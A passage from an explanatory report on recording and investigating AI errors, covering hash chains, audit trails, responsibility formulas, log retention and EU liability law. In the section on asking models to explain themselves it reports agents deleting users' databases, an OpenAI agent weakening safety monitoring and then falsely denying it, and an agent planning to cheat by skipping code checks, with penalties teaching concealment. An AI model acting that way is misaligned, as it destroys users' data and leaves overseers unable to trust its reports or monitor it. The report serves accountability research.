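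This is easy for someone who controls the whole log, since a computer can recalculate all the codes in a moment. Deleting the last two entries is even easier, because the remaining four still form a valid chain. The chain protects against tampering by the firm itself only if somebody outside the firm holds a recent code. For example, the firm could print h<sub>5</sub> on the brief it files. Nobody could then change the first five entries without producing a different code. With SHA-256, the code is 64 characters long and reveals nothing useful about the firm's confidential drafts.

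A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. If the associate had recorded "all citations looked up" at 16:00 without looking up any of them, the chain would preserve the false statement. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that links may be wrong even in a trace that nobody has altered.

Proof of when someone wrote something can still be useful. In *Mata*, a timestamped hash of Schwartz's chat history, held by a third party, could have shown whether he asked ChatGPT about *Varghese* before the judge threatened sanctions, though ChatGPT's answer would still have been false.

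### Recording approvals

Logs that engineers design tend to contain a lot about computers and very little about who made decisions. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose recording both in one place. Their design has three parts:

- **Capture.** Small pieces of software report events as they happen, such as a change to a model's settings. People enter their own decisions through a separate program.
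- **Store.** The events go into a log to which people can add entries but which they are not supposed to edit. A hash chain links the entries.
- **Use.** An auditor checks the chain, then filters the log to reconstruct what happened to a particular model or product.

People can record three kinds of decision. An approval allows something to go ahead, such as the release of a new version. A risk waiver permits an exception to the usual rules for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a statement that something is true, for example that testing is complete. Each record includes who made the decision, the reason, what it covers, any conditions, and references to supporting documents.

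Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. With an audit trail, the bank could quickly find out which version of the chatbot the customer had used, which instructions it was running on, and who had approved its release. The bank would still have to interview staff and study other logs to learn why this customer got bad advice, because, as Ojewale and colleagues state, the trail puts events in order without showing that one caused another.

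The design suits a bank better than a law firm that wants to trace one bad citation. Every event has fields for the model, the training data and the product, but a particular step's input and output have to go into a general field for details. To protect privacy, the sample software for a running chatbot stores a hash of each request and response, and optionally a short preview. If somebody later produces a paragraph, the hash can confirm that the chatbot wrote exactly that text. But the paragraph can't be recovered from the hash, so the search for the origin of case X would fail unless somebody had kept the text elsewhere.

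The proposal would let two organisations link their records without sharing them. The chatbot's developer could give the firm a signed reference to an entry in its own log, along with the model's version and a hash of the response. The firm could then show which model had written the paragraph, and an investigator entitled to see the developer's log would know which entry to request.

Ojewale and colleagues have written a small, open-source program that implements part of the design and lets developers add such a trail to common tools with a few lines of code. The published work reports no auditor using it on a real incident, and the researchers call for field experiments to test whether having a trail changes what people do.

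A record of an approval is more useful if it also shows what the approver saw. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) describes a system in which an AI agent, before doing something risky, must show a person the action, the reason for it and its likely effects. The person can approve, change or refuse it. The system records the decision cryptographically and tracks how often people overrule the agent. These records could help with NIST's concern that people click "allow" by reflex. Someone who approved 500 requests in a row, each within two seconds, probably didn't consider them, even though every approval in the log is genuine. This is also a proposal, but it would not be hard to test.

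Even accurate records can create confusion about what somebody approved. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) studies systems whose stated rule for when two records refer to the same thing differs from the rule they follow in practice. One example is a version number that goes up with every edit to a text. At the law firm, the partner might approve draft 2, and the filing program might then correct a page number and call the result draft 3. If the firm's policy treats both drafts as the same brief but the software treats draft 3 as a new one, the partner has approved the brief under the policy, yet the log appears to show that the firm filed a brief nobody had approved, even though every entry is correct. The paper is purely theoretical, but the firm can easily avoid this problem by deciding in advance which changes require a new approval.

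### Calculating responsibility from the record

Some researchers want the record to show each party's share of responsibility as well as what happened. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that harm from AI agents often comes from combinations of parts that are each safe alone. Inspecting each part separately won't reveal the problem, so each company can blame the others. They conclude that using agents responsibly requires records that let someone measure each party's contribution, trace it, and stop the agent before it causes harm.

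Their attribution function measures how much a party p raised the probability of a harm ω in a run τ:

$$\kappa(p,\omega,\tau) = \Pr[\omega \mid \tau] - \Pr[\omega \mid \tau_{-p}]$$

The run τ<sub>−p</sub> is the same one with p's relevant decisions removed or neutralised. A party's share of responsibility, ρ, is proportional to κ if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Whatever the individual parties do not bear goes to institutions that could have prevented or absorbed the harm, such as bodies that set standards:

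$$\sum_{p} \rho(p,\omega) + \rho_{\text{inst}}(\omega) = 1$$

For the invented brief, the parties are the chatbot's maker, the associate and the partner. Any one of them could have kept case X out of court, so κ is 1 − 0 = 1 for each. All three could have foreseen the problem, so they get equal shares. But the formulas do not determine how large those shares are. Giving each party a third and the institutions nothing satisfies every condition, and so does giving each party a tenth and the institutions the remaining 70%.

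The function also has the main weakness of the but-for test. Each of the two campers whose fires merged has a κ of 0, so neither would bear any responsibility and institutions would bear all of it. The Shapley value handles this case better.

A responsibility tensor is a table with three directions instead of two. It contains a number R for each combination of a party, a harm and a dimension of responsibility d<sub>k</sub>, such as law, professional standards or everyday practice. To get a party's overall share, somebody chooses a weight w<sub>k</sub> for each dimension and adds up the results:

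$$\rho(p,\omega) = \sum_{k} w_k\, R[p,\omega,d_k]$$

Suppose the partner scores 0.6 for professional standards and 0.2 for practice, while the associate scores 0.2 and 0.6. If the two dimensions have equal weight, each person's share is 0.4. If professional standards get three-quarters of the weight, the partner's share rises to 0.5 and the associate's falls to 0.3.

Hu and colleagues accept that people will disagree about the weights and want them recorded before anybody uses the system, so that the disagreement is visible. That is a good reason to record them, but the two ways of calculating ρ can conflict. The first requires equal shares for the partner and the associate, since their κ is the same and both could foresee the harm, while the second allows their shares to differ.

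The worked "incident" is a run from WebArena, a set of test tasks for agents that use websites. The researchers trained a monitor to read an unfinished run and warn when failure was close. It sorts what the agent is doing into a small number of states, two of which they use to assign responsibility:

| State | Risk score | Average point in the run | Who they say contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search query that does not fit the task | 0.510 | 25% | The developer of the agent's search skill, who set no limits on what it could retrieve |
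| Leaving the site to use an outside search engine | 0.434 | 40% | The platform's operator, who did not restrict navigation |

They also assign some responsibility to the agent's developer, who had not tested how the parts worked together, and almost none to the user. They do not calculate each party's share.

This example does not establish who was at fault. The risk scores, which come from many partly completed runs, indicate that failure tends to follow these states. An agent that has misunderstood its task may well search for the wrong thing, leave the site and then fail, but restricting navigation would not correct the misunderstanding. To support the claim about the operator, somebody would have to add the restriction and rerun the task to see whether it succeeded. The monitor also does not link states to companies; the researchers made that judgment.

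In tests of the warnings on four benchmarks, the trained monitors predicted failure much better than chance and better than a language model without special training. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to stop an agent in time, but the method for dividing responsibility remains a proposal.

Hu and colleagues also discuss the objection that this record-keeping is expensive and favours large companies. They reply that the real barrier to the use of agents is lack of trust, and cite business surveys and research on self-driving cars. That may be true, but it doesn't show that customers would trust an agent more because of its logs. The cost is easier to justify for an agent that can delete a database than for one that suggests restaurants.

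### Labels and traces in software development

Programmers already keep better provenance records than most lawyers or scientists. Git stores each change to the code with its author, the time and a message. It also identifies each change by a hash that covers the previous change's hash, so the history is a hash chain. Many outsiders hold copies of a popular open project, so they could detect an owner who altered the history and recalculated the hashes.

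The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has long used labels in these messages to record who did what. Its guidance on AI coding assistants adds one for AI:

| Label | What it records |
|---|---|
| Assisted-by | The AI tool and model version that helped, and any specialised tools for analysing code |
| Reviewed-by, Tested-by | People who state that they reviewed or tested the change |
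| Signed-off-by | The person who certifies the right to submit the change, and those who passed it on |
| Fixes | The earlier change that introduced the bug which this one repairs |

The guidance forbids AI tools from adding a "Signed-off-by" label. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The labels therefore record the AI's contribution separately from the person responsible. When an agent uses a person's login, its logs don't distinguish the two. The "Fixes" label also records where an error originated, and a researcher could combine it with "Assisted-by" to estimate how often AI-assisted changes introduce bugs.

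However, a label covers a whole change, so if one line of a 200-line change contains a bug, an "Assisted-by" label does not show whether the model or the programmer wrote that line. Git's "blame" command finds the last change to each line, but that change may only have adjusted the spacing. The label also leaves out the prompt, so nobody can tell whether the model misunderstood a good instruction or followed a bad one. These labels are declared links in Wang and colleagues' sense, because people add them themselves. Even so, they would have made Amazon's dispute about its outages easier to settle.

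Many companies record what their software does as it runs using OpenTelemetry, a shared format for tracing a request through several programs. A trace consists of spans. Each span describes one operation, such as a call to a model, with its start and end times and the identity of the operation that triggered it. An engineer can therefore follow a request from a customer's click to a database on another company's computers. OpenLineage similarly tracks the movement of data. Wang and colleagues consider both useful foundations, but they found few formats that cover an agent's evidence, memory, tool calls and final claims together.

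At the law firm, a shared format would record the associate's request to the chatbot and every operation it triggered, until the paragraph appeared on the screen. The chatbot's trace would end there, because ordinary copying and pasting does not carry the trace's identifier into the brief. The word processor's history would show the pasted paragraph but not its source. To connect the two records, the firm could use an editor that records where pasted text came from, or compare the brief with its saved chatbot responses. The comparison is simple if the associate changed nothing, and gets harder as the associate rewrites more of the paragraph.

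## Missing, false and withheld records

Even a well-designed log may not help an investigator. The software may have stopped writing entries without anyone noticing, an entry may be false, or whoever holds the log may refuse to hand it over.

### Three months of lost entries

OpenAI keeps an audit log for companies that build products on its models. The log covers administrative events, such as creating an access key or adding a user to a project. In November 2025 the company split a large service into smaller ones, and one of the new services lacked a setting needed to publish its audit events. OpenAI explained in a public account of the incident that those events were lost.

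OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of entries, and an unrelated fault had disrupted its existing monitoring. It learned of the problem from customers in February 2026. Engineers released a fix in a little over two hours.

The lost events were much harder to recover. OpenAI's cloud provider had no detailed history of changes to the database, and OpenAI's own systems had kept only part of one. The company began rebuilding 18 kinds of event from the remaining data. It could not restore the details of who had acted, including the user, the key and the internet address. For six kinds of change, it could reconstruct only the latest update to each item.

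These gaps could prevent investigators from finding out who was responsible. Suppose someone gives an access key full permissions on Monday, an agent uses the key to delete a database, and someone narrows the permissions on Tuesday. The rebuilt log would show only Tuesday's change, and not who made it. OpenAI advised customers to consult their own records of identities and changes, which helps only customers who have them.

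A hash chain would not have caught this failure, because it protects only the entries that reach the log. The remedy is to monitor the log itself. An error alert works only if the failing program reports its error and the alert system is running. It is safer to watch for entries that should arrive and don't. If events of one kind arrive independently at an average rate of λ per day, the chance of seeing none for t days is

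$$P(\text{no events}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

With an average of one event a day, a day with no events means little, since it happens by chance 37% of the time. Five such days in a row happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so an alert at that point would seldom be false. OpenAI could notice a silence much sooner because it handles events from all its customers. It now checks each type of event separately for unexpected drops, which matters because the total may hardly change when a rare type disappears. It is also adding a second source by recording in its databases who took each action.

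A small customer that creates two keys a year can't tell from a week with no key-creation entries whether the log is working. It could create a harmless test key every night and check that it appears in the log. It could also compare the log with the keys in the account, because a key with no record of its creation means that an entry is missing.

### Asking a model why it did something

A model may admit its actions, as the Replit and Cursor agents did after deleting their users' databases, or it may deny them. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so.

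A model's confessions and denials are both weak evidence, because nothing ensures that its explanation of an earlier action describes what caused that action. When a user asks for an explanation, the model receives the conversation so far and writes a probable continuation. A different model, given the same conversation and told that it had deleted the database, could write an equally convincing apology.

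Reasoning the model wrote before it acted is better evidence, because the outcome could not have influenced it, but it may still leave out what mattered. Researchers can test for such omissions by adding a cue to a question to push the model towards a particular answer, then checking whether its written reasoning mentions the cue. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues to support the earlier warning about written reasoning.

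In a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, one of OpenAI's agents wrote out a plan to cheat during a test by skipping the checks on its code, so anyone who read its reasoning could see what it intended. But the study also found that penalising models for writing about cheating can teach them to hide it. An investigator should therefore ask the developer whether it rewarded or penalised the model during training for what it wrote in its reasoning. If it did, the absence of a bad plan in the text is much weaker evidence that the model didn't have one.

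Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, distinguish stories that merely rationalise an outcome from explanations that can be tested. Cursor's agent gave a testable explanation when it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the testing environment. An engineer could restart the agent just before the deletion, in a safe copy of the system, and run it 20 times as before, then 20 times with a label marking the volume as live data. Suppose, using invented figures, that it deleted the volume in 12 of the unlabelled runs and one of the labelled runs. The explanation would then look plausible. If the label made little difference, with 12 deletions without it and 11 with it, the guess would not be the main problem.

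This test needs the full inputs and the exact model version, so a confession is most useful when the company has kept a good log. In that case, it is mainly a source of ideas about what to test.

### Three holders and their interests

Even when a complete record exists, it is usually in several places. Ezell and colleagues describe what an AI developer, the company that deploys its product and the user can each contribute. For the invented brief, it might look like this:

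| Holder | What it has | Why it might prefer to keep it private |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's maker | Standing instructions, search results, the model's reasoning, and a history of updates | A recent update may have made invented cases more common |
| Law firm | Written procedures, drafts, deadlines and approvals | The deadline may have left no time for the lookup |
| Associate | Chats on a personal account, browser settings, and their own memory | They may have seen a warning and ignored it |

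Each of them also has a reason to release only the part that helps its case. The chatbot's maker could publish the prompt "with citations" and withhold the update, while the firm could publish its procedure and withhold the deadline. Both documents would be genuine, but anyone who saw only one would reach the wrong conclusion.

Access to records is also unequal. According to Ezell and colleagues, a user who reports a problem to OpenAI can include the conversation's identifier, which lets the company find its logs, but the user cannot see them. The company may need the user's help too, because it may not know which permissions the user had given the agent or which programs were on the user's computer.

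Some records expire before anybody asks for them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they normally stored nothing. Deloitte delivered its report to the Australian government in July 2025, and a journalist raised the false references in August, by which time a 30-day log could easily have expired.

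Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if somebody needs to investigate. They also suggest longer periods for risky uses, such as agents that help with financial decisions or can spend a user's money. This seems sensible as long as the customer can trigger the extension. If only the vendor can, the logs may be deleted before it replies to a complaint.

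### Privilege, personal data, secrets and cost

A company may have a good reason to withhold a log. For a law firm, the strongest is lawyer-client privilege, which generally keeps confidential communications about legal advice out of evidence. An associate who asks a chatbot for an argument may describe the weakest points of the client's case, and the opposing side could use that description against the client. Whether a prompt is privileged may depend on who wrote it, why, and what the chatbot's maker promises about confidentiality.

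However, privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts. A judge can still ask the associate whether anyone looked up the case. The judge also needs very little of the chat to trace a false citation, perhaps one request and one paragraph. In *Mata*, the lawyer gave the court his chat history, which was useful evidence.

Claiming privilege can also create a conflict of interest, because the privilege belongs to the client but secrecy may benefit the lawyer. A client who lost a case because of invented citations might want to show the judge that the lawyer had asked for the citations and never checked them. The client should get independent advice before the firm claims privilege over a log that could show the firm was at fault.

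Personal data is a better reason to delete part of a log than to delete all of it. A hospital's log of an AI tool's use contains patients' names and scans, but an investigator may need only the model's version, the warning it gave and the time the radiologist opened it. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing logs with anonymised identifiers for users and sessions. Free text is harder to anonymise, since a prompt about an unusual divorce may identify the client even if it contains no names.

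Trade secrets raise a similar problem. The maker may not want competitors to read the chatbot's standing instructions, and it certainly won't hand over the model. But it can usually disclose the version number and the paragraph the user received, because the user has already seen the latter. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues propose letting investigators examine a model on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection.

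Storage cost is the weakest of the four reasons. Agents do produce a lot of text, mainly because each step usually sends the model everything that came before. If each of 100 steps adds 4 kilobytes, a log that saves every input in full takes up

$$4 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 20{,}200 \text{ kilobytes}$$

or about 20 megabytes. Saving each piece of text once, with a note of which steps received it, takes 0.4 megabytes. For a company with a million such runs a day, keeping six months of logs would mean storing about 3,600 terabytes the first way and 72 the second. If a terabyte costs $20 a month, the monthly bill falls from about $72,000 to $1,440. A company that wants to save money should remove the repetition before it considers deleting the inputs, which Chen and colleagues found so useful for locating the responsible step.

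### Showing one entry and hiding the rest

Selective disclosure lets the holder of a log reveal one entry and prove that it is genuine without revealing the others. One way is to calculate a separate code for each entry:

$$c_i = H(e_i \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here e<sub>i</sub> is the entry, H is a hash function like those described earlier, and r<sub>i</sub> is a long random number that the firm keeps secret. The firm sends the codes to an outsider, such as its insurer, on the day it makes the entries. If a judge later wants to see entry 3, the firm hands over e<sub>3</sub> and r<sub>3</sub>, and the judge checks that they produce the code the insurer received.

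The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if entry 5 could only be "approved" or "refused", anyone could calculate the code for both and see which matched.

The method also reveals omissions. A firm that shows entries 3 and 5 cannot deny that entry 4 existed, so the judge can ask what it contains and decide whether the firm has a good enough reason to withhold it. But if the firm has deleted entry 4, the judge can't recover it from the entry's code.

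To guard against deletion, the firm could use third-party custody, giving the outsider an encrypted copy of the whole log. The outsider couldn't read the log without the key, and the firm couldn't destroy the outsider's copy. Because the firm might lose the key, perhaps on purpose, it could split the key between two other parties, who would have to cooperate to open the log under a court order.

Custody costs money, and a custodian with logs from hundreds of firms is an attractive target for thieves, who might steal the keys as well. Custody would be excessive for most briefs. I think it is easier to justify for an agent that can move money or delete a company's data, where the vendor and the customer are likely to blame each other.

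### Logging duties in the EU's AI Act

So far, keeping and sharing records has been voluntary. The European Union's AI Act will make some of this compulsory for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications, and systems that are part of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

| Article | Who it applies to | Main duty |
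|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | Providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, who use a system in their work | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |

The European Union postponed these duties in an amendment of July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, so some may never need to keep a log. Even so, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

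The duty to log is also rather general. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the log must help to identify risks and to monitor the system once it is in use. The Act sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An investigator needs that last field to find a missed check, so it is a pity that other high-risk systems don't have to record it.

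Technical standards could fill in the details, but most don't exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

Logs must be kept for at least six months unless other laws, particularly data protection law, require something different. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* reproduce this exception for both providers and deployers. The rule covers only logs "under their control". A hospital that uses an AI tool on the vendor's computers may control almost none of the log, so it should ask for a copy in the contract.

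Deployers must also assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, many small companies assume an organisational chart is enough to prove they have done so. Better evidence would be a named reviewer, a rule for when that person should step in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

The amendment lets the EU's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to check whether it is following the Act. This power helps keep records from disappearing. When the office prepares a decision against a company, the company gets selective disclosure of the office's file, under negotiated terms that protect business secrets. If the parties can't agree on the terms, the office sets them.

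But the AI Office may use what it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the Act, so a person who wants compensation can't count on getting evidence from it. The Act would probably not cover the invented law firm. It treats AI that helps judges research the law as high-risk, but not a chatbot that helps one side's lawyer. Most coding agents fall outside the Act too.

### When a court may presume a defect

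The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives injured people a way to obtain evidence. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it treats software as a product. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers damage to people, but not companies, from products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

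Suppose an AI tool for reading brain scans goes on sale in 2027 and a hospital buys it. The tool fails to flag a bleed, the radiologist misses it too, and the patient suffers lasting harm. To win a claim against the tool's maker, the patient has to prove the damage, a defect in the tool, and a causal link between them. But the patient doesn't have the test results or the logs, which the maker holds.

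According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the case plausible can require the defendant to hand over relevant evidence it holds. If the defendant does not, the court must presume that the product was defective. The law firm CMS calls the article containing this rule a departure from current law. The maker can try to rebut the presumption, and the patient must still prove the damage and the causal link. The maker will probably argue that the radiologist would have missed the bleed anyway.

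A presumption is reasonable because silence is itself evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the products in such disputes are defective. Makers of sound products hand over their logs 90% of the time and makers of defective ones 20% of the time. If a maker hands over nothing, the chance that its product is defective is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.89$$

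If privacy rules and expired logs meant that makers of sound products could disclose their records only 30% of the time, the chance that the product was faulty, given the same silence, would be only 53%. This is another reason to develop selective disclosure, which lets a judge see the relevant entries without exposing patient information or trade secrets. A refusal to disclose is more suspicious when disclosure is easier.

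However, if a maker has to hand over only the evidence it has, it could reduce its risk by recording less. The AI Act's logging duties should partly address this problem from 2028, when they start to apply to AI in medical devices. The directive also lets a court presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, and a missing log might count as such a breach.

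CMS expects some makers to respond to the new rules with massive disclosures, and a patient who receives ten million log entries may be no better off than one who receives none. CMS also thinks the maker will have to prepare a summary that the claimant can understand. That would help the patient, but the maker would choose what goes in it, so the patient's expert should be able to check it against the full log.

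The directive would not help with most of the errors in this report. Companies, including PocketOS and the invented law firm, could not claim under it, and it does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent, and explains that the directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

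An AI Liability Directive might have filled some of these gaps, but the EU withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the resulting gaps and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build and supply an AI system. Lawmakers disagree about whether to revive the rules. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a Green member in favour, who drew a comparison with a phone charger that explodes in someone's home, which no one would call innovative.

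### An American draft and guidance from Singapore

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, according to the publication Transformer. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The European directive relies on an injured person to demand the records after something goes wrong, but these evaluators might see them beforehand. The evaluators would be less useful to a customer in a private dispute unless the law let them share what they had seen.

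Scientists, AI companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 produced more detailed, non-binding guidance on what to record. It recommends that authorised people be able to reconstruct an agent's decisions and actions both during a run and afterwards. Developers should log the agent's inputs, its use of tools, the results, and its reasoning, including plans it rejected, and give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. Companies that deploy agents should protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts.

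This guidance is closer to what an investigator needs than the AI Act is, and it applies to ordinary coding agents as well as to high-risk systems. Under the guidance, developers should also log how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions, but nobody can measure that influence from a log alone, as with the old briefs attached to the associate's prompt.

The guidance also covers records split among several companies. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is supposed to keep the records consistent across companies. In the PocketOS case, the equivalent would probably be Cursor, which could log every command its agent sent. But Cursor could not have recorded that Railway kept disaster backups elsewhere, or why Crane had created such a powerful token. It would have needed Railway and Crane to cooperate, and after the deletion each had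 a reason to be selective about what to share. The amended AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and most of their suppliers to agree in writing on what information and access the supplier will give. Companies that use agents for other work could put a similar clause in their contracts, before an incident gives anyone a reason to withhold records.
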